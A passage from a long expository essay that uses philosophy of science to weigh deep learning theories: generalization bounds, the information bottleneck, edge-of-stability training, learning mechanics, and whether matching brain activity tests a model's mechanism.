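Wilson also reproduces the puzzling behaviour in a well-understood model. He fits data with a polynomial that has powers of $x$ up to 150, and penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. The penalty reduces the polynomial to a line when the points lie on one, but the polynomial can still use its high powers to fit pure noise exactly. He calls this a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that does not exclude complicated ones.

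So the capacity explanation has failed, and Wilson doesn't defend it. It is less clear how to judge the broader programme of explaining generalization by simplicity. The two frameworks he uses date from 1984 and 1999, so they weren't invented to explain the random-label experiment, but he applies them to it after the fact. A better candidate for a new fact is that larger networks end up simpler. If these bounds are to explain why adding weights often helps, large trained networks must, counterintuitively, be more compressible than small ones. They are by one measure of how many parameters the data determine, and some recent bounds do get tighter as networks grow. Wilson admits that it is still an open question why this happens.

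A weakness of the newer bounds is that the theorist may choose any $P(h)$, and a bad choice makes the bound loose but never false. Evidence could still refute the empirical claim that networks generalize when and because they are compressible. If a network generalized well but every attempt to compress it failed, that would be awkward for Wilson, though he could blame the compression method.

Kuhn would have recognised the disagreement about what the experiment meant. Zhang and colleagues presented it as a counterexample that called for rethinking generalization, and still held that view in 2021. Wilson sees it as a puzzle that old tools solve. Even if Wilson is right, part of what students learn had to change, because a standard textbook he quotes warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

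### The information bottleneck

Another theory attributed good generalization to what networks discard. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T).$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $T$ is known. The suit of a randomly drawn playing card has two bits of uncertainty. Learning that the card is red leaves one bit, so colour and suit share one bit of mutual information.

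In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby applied this to the layers of a network. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label and $T$ the activity of one layer. They tracked $I(X;T)$, the amount of information the layer preserves about the input, and $I(T;Y)$, the amount it preserves about the label. Both quantities rose during a first phase, called fitting. In a later compression phase, $I(X;T)$ fell while $I(T;Y)$ kept rising. For example, a layer that helps tell cats from dogs might discard the colour of the sofa in the picture. They proposed that this compression causes good generalization and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples.

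Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested all three claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. According to the blog post *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2017), they first reproduced the original result with code from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. The units in the original network used the nonlinear function tanh, which flattens out at $-1$ and $1$. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, the function $\max(0,x)$ that many modern networks use, the compression phase disappeared.

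The reason lies in how the experimenters measured information. They sorted each unit's activity into bins and treated all values in the same bin as equal. In a made-up example, a single tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the bins are 0.1 wide. With a weight of 0.2, the unit's activity is about 0.20, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66. These values fall into four different bins, so the unit preserves two bits of information about the input. If training raises the weight to 2, all four values exceed 0.96 and fall into the same bin, so the measured information drops to zero. A ReLU unit with a weight of 2 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, which still fall into different bins. The tanh network thus shows a compression phase because its weights grow and its units saturate.

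The claim that compression depends on randomness in training also failed. The journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* reports that compression also appeared when each training step used the full dataset, which removes the randomness. Saxe and colleagues also found cases in which compression and generalization did not occur together. Part of the idea survived, because hidden layers do compress any part of the input that is irrelevant to the task. But they do this while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards, and their total information about the input may rise throughout.

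The originators kept working on the theory. Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), collects the 2017 work and three later manuscripts. One, written with Tishby and Amichai Painsky in 2019, is on how compression relates to generalization, and another develops a "dual" version of the bottleneck. By then, one of the later manuscripts had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, but the other two and the famous 2017 work had not.

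*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examined the measurement more closely. An ordinary trained network has no randomness, so the same input always produces the same activity. If no two inputs in the dataset produce exactly the same activity, then the activity $T$ identifies the input completely, and $I(X;T)$ equals $H(X)$ whatever the network has learned. $I(X;T)$ therefore can't fall during training, so the quantity that fell in the earlier experiments must have been something else.

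To get a quantity that could change, they added random noise to every layer:

$$T_\ell^{(\sigma)} = T_\ell + Z_\ell, \qquad Z_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

$T_\ell$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The noise makes two inputs with nearly the same activity hard to tell apart, so the network does lose information. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the noise was also present during training, and that the noisy networks behaved enough like ordinary ones to stand in for them.

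Goldfeld and colleagues did observe compression with this method. It happened because inputs of the same class produced increasingly similar activity, forming clusters. They showed that the old binning method also measures clustering, so the earlier experimenters had measured a real effect but mislabelled it. But Goldfeld and colleagues, too, found evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

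The better measurement supported the phenomenon but weakened the theory's central causal claim, whereas fixing a faulty auxiliary hypothesis usually helps a theory, as Clairaut's corrected calculation helped Newton's. A falsificationist can count all three original claims as refuted in their general form. A follower of Lakatos might ask whether the idea has since led to new facts, and the clustering is the best candidate. In 2020, other researchers reported that at the end of training, the last hidden layer's responses to each class gather tightly around a class average, and that these averages are equally spaced. Later theorists derived this pattern from the training objective and a penalty on large weights, without using the two phases, so it counts only a little in the bottleneck theory's favor.

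The general idea that networks learn by compressing is still popular, but it now covers different claims. Wilson's bounds are about how small a file can hold the network. Evidence for them therefore doesn't support Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim, which was about how much a layer's activity reveals about the input.

### Training at the edge of stability

The third example involves a number. Gradient descent changes the weights by a step in the direction that reduces the error most steeply. Suppose there is only one weight $\theta$, and the error is a simple bowl with curvature $a$:

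$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - s\,a\,\theta_t = (1 - sa)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $s$ is the step size, or learning rate. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom of the bowl by $1 - sa$, so the weight converges only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means

$$a < \frac{2}{s}.$$

With $s = 0.01$, the limit is 200. If the curvature is 190, the factor is $-0.9$, and the weight overshoots the bottom by less each time. If the curvature is 210, the factor is $-1.1$, and after 50 steps the weight is about 117 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

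A real network has millions of weights, but near any point the landscape can be approximated by many such bowls in different directions. The steepest bowl determines whether training is stable. Its curvature is the sharpness, the same $\lambda_{\max}$ that had limited power to explain generalization.

Textbook optimization theory generalizes this argument to curved surfaces of any shape. If the curvature never exceeds $K$, then for a step along the gradient $g$,

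$$L(\theta - sg) \leq L(\theta) - s\Big(1 - \frac{sK}{2}\Big)\lVert g \rVert^2.$$

The error is therefore certain to fall at every step as long as $s$ is less than $2/K$. The natural advice is to find out how sharp the landscape is and choose a small enough step.

Jeremy Cohen and co-workers reported in 2021 that networks don't train in this comfortable region. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), which Cohen also co-wrote, describes the experiment. Cohen's team trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with several step sizes, using all the data at every step. In each case the sharpness rose to $2/s$, then hovered at or just above that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. So the sharpness should settle near 200 with a step size of 0.01, and near 100 with 0.02.

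This reverses the textbook's order. The engineer picks a step size, and the network moves to a part of the landscape whose sharpness matches it. As with the capacity bound, the theorem is still true. But its guarantee requires a sharpness below $2/s$, so it doesn't apply for much of training and can't explain the networks' success.

One would expect training at the edge to blow up, as it does in the bowl with a curvature of 210. It doesn't because the landscape isn't an exact bowl. Suppose the weights have drifted a distance $u$ along the sharpest direction $v$. To the next order of approximation, the gradient there is

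$$\nabla L(\theta + uv) \approx \nabla L(\theta) + u\,a\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2\,\nabla a(\theta).$$

As the weights swing from side to side, $u$ changes sign and the middle term roughly cancels out. The last term contains $u^2$, which is positive on both sides, so its effect adds up. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights towards lower curvature $a$. When the sharpness rises above $2/s$, the swings grow and the push gets stronger until the sharpness drops below that limit. The swings then die down, and the sharpness starts climbing again.

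Alex Damian and co-workers published a general account of this self-stabilization in 2022. By 2025, Cohen and others could model the whole path of the weights as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, plus oscillations. Simon and colleagues report that the predicted paths closely match experiments on realistic networks.

This is a much stronger test than the other two. If the sharpness depended only on the data and the architecture, we would not expect it to change with the step size, let alone land on $2/s$ each time. The match is therefore good evidence that the stability limit controls the plateau. Theorists deserve less credit than if they had predicted the plateau, though, because the limit was already known and they explained the plateau only after experimenters had seen it. Only the later calculations of whole training paths went beyond the result they were built to explain.

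Nobody had to abandon gradient descent or the stability limit to explain the plateau. Theorists kept one more term in the approximation.

Nobody still has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The cleanest results are also for training on all the data at once, whereas engineers normally use random batches and more elaborate update rules.

### Learning mechanics

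Simon and his thirteen co-authors think that results like this one are early pieces of a general theory. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics, and want it to predict average, large-scale properties of training instead of proving worst-case guarantees. They see five kinds of evidence that such a theory is on its way:

- *Solvable cases.* If one removes the nonlinear functions from a deep network, its training becomes simple enough to calculate. In suitable conditions, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often behave similarly.
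- *Limits.* Networks with infinitely many units per layer are easier to analyse than finite ones, much as the gas laws come from imagining infinitely many particles.
- *Empirical laws.* The sharpness plateau is one. Another is that test error falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation.
- *Theories of the settings.* Engineers choose step sizes, batch sizes and widths largely by trial and error, and theorists can now work out how some of these choices should depend on one another.
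- *Universal behaviour.* Image generators with different architectures, for example, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

An early theory of infinitely wide networks conflicted with how real networks learn. Theorists shrank the starting weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, which kept the signals from exploding. They could then solve the training exactly, but the hidden layers barely changed, whereas real networks learn new internal features. Theorists fixed this by shrinking the last layer's weights in proportion to $1/\text{width}$ instead, which forces the rest of the network to change more.

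Other theorists extended the repair to deep networks and derived rules for how the learning rate should vary with width. These rules led to a new prediction that the best learning rate found on a small network should still be nearly the best on a much larger one. In tests with transformers on text from Wikipedia, the best learning rate stayed almost constant as width grew under the new rules, but fell under the standard ones. The repair therefore counts as progress in Lakatos's sense, rather than a patch that only restored feature learning, because it led to a new prediction that tests supported. It also saves engineers money. However, the theory is exact only for infinite width and doesn't yet fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

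Simon and colleagues emphasize falsifiable quantitative predictions, and they say what would refute one of their basic assumptions, the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, so finite size saves computation but generally makes performance worse. They write that the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit "that cannot be achieved any other way". This is more than the defenders of neuroconnectionism offered. Still, it would be difficult to show that a benefit can't be achieved in any other way, and Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

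They also acknowledge that the theory would not explain what a particular feature means or which algorithm a given network has learned. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They expect the theory to break down for many small or hand-built networks. It also needs a theory of natural data, which doesn't exist yet. The random-label experiment shows how large that gap is, since the difference between 14% and 90% error came entirely from the labels.

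*Quick Paper Review*, an online critique, praises the paper's clarity, but the reviewer is not persuaded by its title. The reviewer's main complaint is that the field has mostly "retrodicted" phenomena, meaning that it has explained them after people had found them. The reviewer accepts the rules for scaling the learning rate as an exception but adds that one could get them by experiment or from a toy model. Engineers had also told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind was no use for large language models. The reviewer also thinks that a theory that doesn't try to uncover what any particular network has learned would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

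One commenter suggested that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the important structure may be in the data. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiments had already shown this in 2016, and that the learning process must matter too, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data.

The complaint about retrodiction is fair for much of the field, but it conflates whether evidence supports a theory with whether the theory is useful. By Zahar's standard, a known fact can support a theory that nobody built to fit it, so some retrodictions count as evidence. Whether engineers use a theory has little to do with whether it is true. General relativity, for example, had hardly any practical use in 1915. The objection about usefulness counts against Simon and colleagues only because they list usefulness among the theory's goals.

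No experiment can refute "There will be a theory" by next year, so Feyerabend's question about how long to wait applies here too. Simon and colleagues partly answer it by listing ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics can solve in the next decade. The most telling is probably to calculate how fast error falls as model size and data increase, using measurements of the dataset, the architecture and the training method. Researchers have already measured many of these rates, and they aren't simple fractions that a theorist might guess by luck. No theory can yet reliably predict them in realistic settings.

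## Whether matching behaviour and brain activity tests a theory

Neuroscientists usually test a network as a model of the brain by showing it the same pictures or sentences as a person or an animal, and measuring how closely its answers and internal activity match the subject's behaviour and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues doubt that a good match is evidence about mechanism. Whether they are right depends largely on how often a network with a different mechanism from the brain's would match just as well.

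### How to calculate a prediction score

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) sets out the standard procedure for measuring how well one layer of a network predicts neurons, such as those in a monkey's visual cortex. The procedure begins with the first three of these steps, and recordings from real brains also need the fourth.

1. Show the same pictures to the monkey and the network. One common set has 3,200 pictures of computer-generated objects. This gives two tables with a row for each picture. Table $X$ has a column for each unit in the layer, and table $Y$ has a column for each recorded neuron.

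2. For each neuron, find weights $\beta$ that turn the units' activity into a prediction of the neuron's responses $y$. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise
$$\lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$
The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. A layer can have more units than there are pictures, and without the penalty the weights could then fit almost any responses, even random ones.

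3. Test the weights on pictures that played no part in the fitting. Han and colleagues split the pictures into five parts, fit the weights on four and predict the fifth, until each part has had its turn. The raw score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

4. Divide by the noise ceiling. A neuron responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture, and no model can predict this random variation. Suppose the neuron's average responses in two separate sets of repeats correlate at 0.64. Even a perfect model would then correlate with either average at only $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$, so a network with a raw correlation of 0.48 gets a score of $0.48/0.8 = 0.6$.

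Researchers usually report the best layer's median score over all the neurons. A high score requires only that some weighted sum of the units rises and falls from picture to picture much as the neuron does, even if no single unit behaves like any neuron.

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with the brain without fitting weights. For every pair of pictures, researchers measure how different the brain's two responses are and put the results in a table. They make the same table from the network's activity and correlate the two tables. If a brain area responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a car, a matching network should do so too, whatever its individual units do.

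A close relative is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which sums up the comparison in one number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}.$$

Each column first has its mean subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries.

These methods can respond differently to the same change in a network. If we multiply one unit's activity by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten to compensate, the network's score under regression without a penalty stays the same, because the regression can fit new weights that undo the change, but its CKA score will usually change.

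### Different mechanisms with the same results

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to what researchers infer from such matches. Let $M$ be the claim that a network matches human behaviour or brain data, and $S$ the claim that it does what people do. They find that many published arguments, once written out, have this form:

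$$M \rightarrow S, \qquad M, \qquad \text{therefore } S.$$

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody really believes its first premise about something as complex as a brain. Researchers can instead defend $S \rightarrow M$, because a network that works as we do should match our data. But inferring $S$ from $S \rightarrow M$ and $M$ is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst.

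A network can match a brain without working the same way. This follows from multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, as digital and clockwork clocks do. Guest and Martin point out that nobody concludes that digital clocks need winding just because clockwork ones do and both tell the time. It is equally invalid to conclude that networks contain the biological mechanisms of thought because brains do and both correlate with brain scans.

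They also notice that researchers apply $M \rightarrow S$ only to successes. Anyone who believed $M \rightarrow S$ would have to conclude that a network doesn't match human data when it fails to do what people do. When a network fails on adversarial images, researchers instead say that it needs better training or an extra mechanism.

Guest and Martin are right that a match doesn't prove anything about mechanism, but most scientific evidence falls short of proof in the same way. Galle's sighting of Neptune, for example, didn't prove Newton's laws. Guest and Martin also note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. By Bayes' rule, a match can still raise the odds that a proposed mechanism is right. If the right mechanism would match the data 90% of the time and a wrong one 30%, a match triples the odds. If a wrong mechanism would also match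 90% of the time, the odds don't change.

Whether matching behaviour and brain activity tests a theory therefore depends on facts about what is being studied. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. We can measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element and apply it to every other sample because elements are uniform, but we can't do this with wax, because different waxes contain different substances. If there were only one practical way to recognise objects, a network that did it as well as we do would probably share our mechanism. For theories about wiring, however, we can prove that there is always more than one way to produce the same behaviour.

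### Unrolling a loop

Take a recurrent network with a single unit. At each step, the unit receives an input $x_t$ and half of its own previous activity:

$$h_t = \max\left(0,\; x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1}\right), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

If the inputs are 4 and then 1, its activity is 4 and then $1 + 2 = 3$. Now build a feedforward network with two units. Unit A receives the first input. Unit B receives the second input and half of A's activity. With the same inputs, A's activity is 4 and B's is 3. Whatever the two inputs are, both networks end with

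$$\max\left(0,\; x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1)\right).$$

Suppose a theory makes the claim $C$ that the system contains a loop. An experimenter who supplies two inputs and reads the final output can't test $C$, because the network without a loop is certain to pass. Against this rival, $P(\text{pass} \mid C \text{ is false})$ is 1 and the test's severity is 0, however many trials the experimenter runs.

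The two-unit network would fail on a third input because it has no unit to receive it. But one can add a unit C, and keep adding units to cover any finite number of steps. Researchers call this unfolding or unrolling. The article *Consciousness* notes that the equivalence holds only for computations up to some maximum number of steps, and that the feedforward version generally needs many more units and connections.

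In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues used this against theories that explain consciousness by how a system is wired. One is recurrent processing theory, which holds that we see something consciously only when signals travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Another is integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a quantity $\phi$ calculated from how a system's parts affect one another. In a feedforward system, $\phi$ is always zero.

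Their argument has four premises:

- The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that ultimately rest on people's reports.
- For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs.
- No experiment can tell two such systems apart without looking inside them.
- Researchers can't take some kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they want to find out.

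They conclude that these theories are false if the feedforward system can be conscious, and unscientific if their defenders insist that it can't. Imagine that a surgeon replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still enjoys the sound of rain and says so. A defender of recurrent processing theory would have to say that the patient no longer consciously hears it, and no report could support that.

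IIT's proponents accept the mathematics. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a main statement of the theory, describes a recurrent system and a feedforward system that behave identically over at least four steps, and counts only the recurrent one as conscious. *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) replies that consciousness would then have no effect on anything measurable. In that case we couldn't trust people's reports of their experience, which IIT takes as its starting point.

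For theories about wiring in general, the argument is much weaker, because its fourth premise applies only to consciousness. Someone who claims that the visual cortex is recurrent can look at its connections without assuming the conclusion. Even the toy networks differ inside, since the recurrent one uses the same unit at both steps and the feedforward one uses a different unit at each. If we destroy unit A, the feedforward network still responds to the second input, but the recurrent network does not, because it has no other unit. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* makes the related point that unrolled networks tend to behave differently from the originals after an intervention.

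The same article also suggests that unrolling a network the size of a human brain, even for some hundreds of milliseconds, might take "supra-astronomical resources". Doerig and colleagues accept that brains are recurrent because their processing has to fit inside a skull. Behaviour can therefore provide some evidence of recurrence. If a system can combine inputs over many steps, and we add the auxiliary hypothesis that it has few units, then a feedforward design becomes unlikely. This evidence is only as good as our estimate of how many units a feedforward network would need for the same task.

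### When reports are the only evidence

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extended the argument to almost every current theory of consciousness. This includes theories that Doerig and colleagues had exempted because they are about what the brain does rather than how its parts connect. To test a theory of consciousness, an experimenter needs two kinds of data. The theory predicts someone's experience from internal data $o_i$, such as a brain scan, and the experimenter infers the experience from report data $o_r$, such as a button press. The theory fails if

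$$\text{inf}(o_r) \notin \text{pred}(o_i),$$

meaning that the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts.

Suppose the internal data could change while the report stayed the same. Then two systems could both report seeing a cat, although the theory predicts that one sees a cat and the other a dog. The experimenter infers from the reports that both see a cat, so either the theory or the inference is wrong about the second system. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a pair exists for every possible report, as long as the internal data and the reports are independent and the theory makes more than one prediction. They conclude that either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false.

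One might avoid this by defining consciousness as whatever a person can report. The relevant internal data would then depend entirely on the report ($o_i = f(o_r)$), and we would learn nothing from an experiment that we couldn't work out beforehand from the list of possible reports. Kleiner and Hoel prove that such a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

Physicists who study temperature can measure the motion of molecules and, separately, read a thermometer, but no comparable instrument measures experience.

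The proof is most open to doubt where it assumes that a report means the same thing whichever system produces it. It seems reasonable to trust a person who says "I see a cat" more than a machine built to produce the same words. Kleiner and Hoel consider a strict version of this reply, which counts only human reports. They object that an animal's pain behaviour could then never count against a theory that predicted the animal felt no pain. They add that stimulating a human brain might well change its internal data without changing the person's reports. These are good reasons not to ignore other systems, but they don't show that every system's reports deserve equal trust.

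Kleiner and Hoel also deny that Lakatos offers a way out. They correctly say that even he needed tests to tell progressive programmes from degenerating ones. They then claim that a programme must be degenerating if, for every inference we accept, there is a system the theory is wrong about. This doesn't follow, because Lakatos thought all theories had counterexamples and judged a programme by its confirmed new predictions. A theory of consciousness could meet that standard in people while failing for some feedforward machine that nobody has built.

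Most theories of neural networks are not about conscious experience, so researchers can measure what they want to explain and examine the mechanism separately. After checking whether a network matches behaviour, they usually compare its activity with recordings of brain activity. This comparison rules out some networks that behave correctly, but it is less clear that it can identify the right one.

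### Scoring a "brain" with known wiring

Scores for how well networks match real brain activity hardly distinguish between the candidate networks. Han and colleagues compared 15 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with recordings from macaque monkeys. In three of the four visual areas, the networks' scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks with layers designed to copy known properties of V1 did clearly better.

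These networks may all be equally good models, or the method may be unable to tell them apart. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew, and scored six candidates against it, one of which had the same architecture. The candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and a "mixer" network that uses neither convolution nor attention. In most cases, the matching candidate had started training from different random weights than the target. They recorded from 3,000 units per layer, far more than neuroscientists can usually record in a brain area, and the recordings contained no noise.

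With regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The most awkward mistake was identifying ResNet18 as CORnet-S, because a researcher would then conclude that a feedforward network had recurrent connections. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains that networks of the ResNet family become equivalent to recurrent ones if certain layers share the same weights, but the layers of ResNet18 don't, so the identification was still wrong.

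CKA did better and picked the right architecture every time, although some wrong candidates came close. Han and colleagues also measured how clearly a score separates right from wrong:

$$\text{identifiability} = \frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

If the right architecture scores 0.9 and the wrong ones average 0.6, this index is 0.2. Realistic pictures gave a higher index than pictures of texture and noise, even for early layers, but Brain-Score used texture and noise for the early visual areas.

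The aim of these tests was to identify an exact architecture, but neuroscientists more often ask about a general design, such as whether the brain uses something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers against three new targets, excluding each target's own architecture. The table gives the number of layers at which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

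| Target network | With CKA | With regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Scores also varied a lot within each group, so someone who tested only one network of each kind could easily get the wrong answer.

AlexNet predicted activity in the monkey brain about as well as it predicted activity in another AlexNet, or slightly better. The same happened with other networks. A model can therefore score as high as one with the right architecture would, even though the brain's architecture is different from its own.

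Scores are still informative, since the right network usually scored highest. But the conditions were unrealistically good, and the six candidates in the first test always included the right network, whereas no candidate today is a copy of the visual cortex. Researchers have nevertheless drawn different conclusions about the brain's wiring from scores. Han and colleagues mention a study that argued for recurrence partly because recurrent networks predicted neurons' activity better, and another that stressed feedforward connections because purely feedforward networks scored higher than those with branches or shortcuts.

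### Controls for language models

Prediction scores can also mislead when the stimulus is speech, because brain activity and the words of a story both change over time in partly predictable ways. A model may therefore correlate with the brain for reasons that have little to do with language. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper in which the activity of mouse neurons correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

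*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested whether apparent matches survive strict controls. It used brain recordings from 30 people in three datasets and six fairly small language models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B. A model had to predict brain activity better than both a simple baseline and the best of several controls. These included random vectors with as many dimensions as the model's activity, the model's activity shifted in time, and its activity on text with the words shuffled.

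The model had to pass three more tests. Its pattern of similarity to different brain sites had to resemble the pattern of similarity between brain sites. Removing one ability from the model's activity, such as tracking how surprising each word is, had to worsen predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses. The model's match to brain recordings also had to be reasonably close to the recordings' match to each other.

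| Evidence | Comparisons | Positive before strict controls | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts better than the baseline | 414 | 196 | 0 |
| Similar pattern across brain sites | 2,304 | 1,224 | 0 |
| Prediction drops when an ability is removed | 4,320 | 2,710 | 0 |

In the final analysis, which combined all the tests, none of 146 cases passed.

Jia also checked that the tests could detect a match. An artificial signal passed all four tests. When Jia used recordings from one session in place of the model, they passed the test of patterns across sites in one dataset, with 744 of 864 comparisons positive. In another dataset, recordings from other people failed the same test.

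The result is a good reason to distrust scores without controls, but weak evidence that language models and brains have little in common. Only 35 of the 414 raw correlations were above zero, so most of the predictions had failed before any strict control was applied. It is also unclear whether a correct model would have passed, because only the artificial signal passed every test and nobody ran the full set on real brain recordings. A model also had to beat the best control rather than a typical one, and some controls, such as the model's activity with the context reversed, still contain information about the words. Jia acknowledges that the controls may remove some real language-related activity, and limits the conclusion to these models and data.

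### How similar two brains are

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) defends comparisons with brain activity but proposes a better standard for passing them. Alan Turing proposed to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Feather and colleagues agree that matching behaviour isn't enough, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They also require the model's internal activity to be as similar to a brain's as one brain's is to another's.

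How well one animal's brain predicts another's sets a different limit from the noise ceiling, which depends on how consistently the same brain responds to repeated stimuli. The limit between animals is usually lower. Suppose a model scores 0.54 after the correction for noise, and one monkey's brain predicts another's with a score of only 0.60. The model has then reached 90% of a reasonable target, even though 0.54 looks mediocre on its own.

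Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% on common tests of inferior temporal cortex in macaques, and nearly 90% in the visual cortex of mice. Models still scored much lower in part of the primate frontal cortex. They conclude that researchers should look for harder tests of vision instead of trying to make small gains on the old ones.

Formally, let $d$ be any measure of the distance between two sets of activity. The test compares the distances between animals with the distances between the model $m$ and each animal:

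$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{d(i,j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{d(m,i)\}.$$

A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets, and if its distances are not systematically larger.

The first condition is too easy to meet with few animals. With three monkeys and a symmetric measure, each set contains three distances. Even if the model's three distances are all larger than the other three, a standard two-sided rank test gives a $p$-value of 0.10, so no model could fail at the usual 5% level. The second condition helps, but researchers would still have to decide how large a gap to accept.

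Applying the test to the known networks that Han and colleagues used reveals a more basic problem. A second ResNet18, trained from different starting weights, differs from the first roughly as one monkey differs from another. For some layers, CORnet-S predicted the first ResNet18 better than the second ResNet18 did, so it would have met the standard for those layers despite having the wrong wiring.

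Feather and colleagues have a partial answer, because they let researchers choose the measure and recommend the strictest one that suits the question. CKA avoided this particular mistake. Feather and colleagues also accept controlled experiments as a possible measure, which would meet part of Bowers and colleagues' objection. Their test is a sensible way to decide when a model predicts well enough, but passing it is evidence about mechanism only if the chosen measure can detect a wrong mechanism.

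### What a score needs before it supports a theory

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a general account of when benchmark scores justify a conclusion. They write mainly about machine learning, but their scheme applies equally well to brain data. If $B$ is the set of scores, $A$ the additional assumptions and $I$ the conclusion, then

$$B \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

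The most modest conclusion from a test score is that the model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind. This follows if the test data had no influence on the model, are independent samples from the population of interest, and are numerous enough. Larger conclusions need more assumptions. To infer from ImageNet scores that the field is getting better at image classification, one must also assume that the progress carries over to other collections of images and that ImageNet is a fair stand-in for the general task.

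Drawing a conclusion from low scores also requires assumptions. In a contest to predict how young people's lives would turn out, every model did badly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. Before concluding this, they would have to show that the sample was large enough and that the data weren't missing important facts about the participants. Jia's negative result needs the same sort of check.

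Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it requires, gathering evidence for and against each one, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, someone who claims that the visual cortex relies on recurrence because recurrent networks predict its activity better must assume that the pictures and recorded neurons are representative, that the networks differ in little besides recurrence, and that recurrent networks would not have predicted better if the cortex were feedforward. The Duhem–Quine problem therefore affects successful predictions as well as failed ones.

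The mix-up between ResNet18 and CORnet-S counts against the last of these assumptions, at least for regression. Without better evidence for that assumption, the researcher should claim only that certain recurrent networks predict certain neurons' responses to a certain kind of picture. Han and colleagues suggest designing pictures on which rival architectures should respond differently. For example, testing whether distant parts of a picture affect each other's processing could distinguish a densely connected network from one with only local connections. They also think researchers may have to establish the architecture with the ordinary tools of neuroscience, independently of prediction scores.

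## What wiring evidence can decide

Tracing a brain's wiring is the most direct way to establish its architecture, and it can reveal a loop that we couldn't detect from behaviour alone. It is less obvious how much we can learn from the connections about what a circuit computes, or how it came to compute it.

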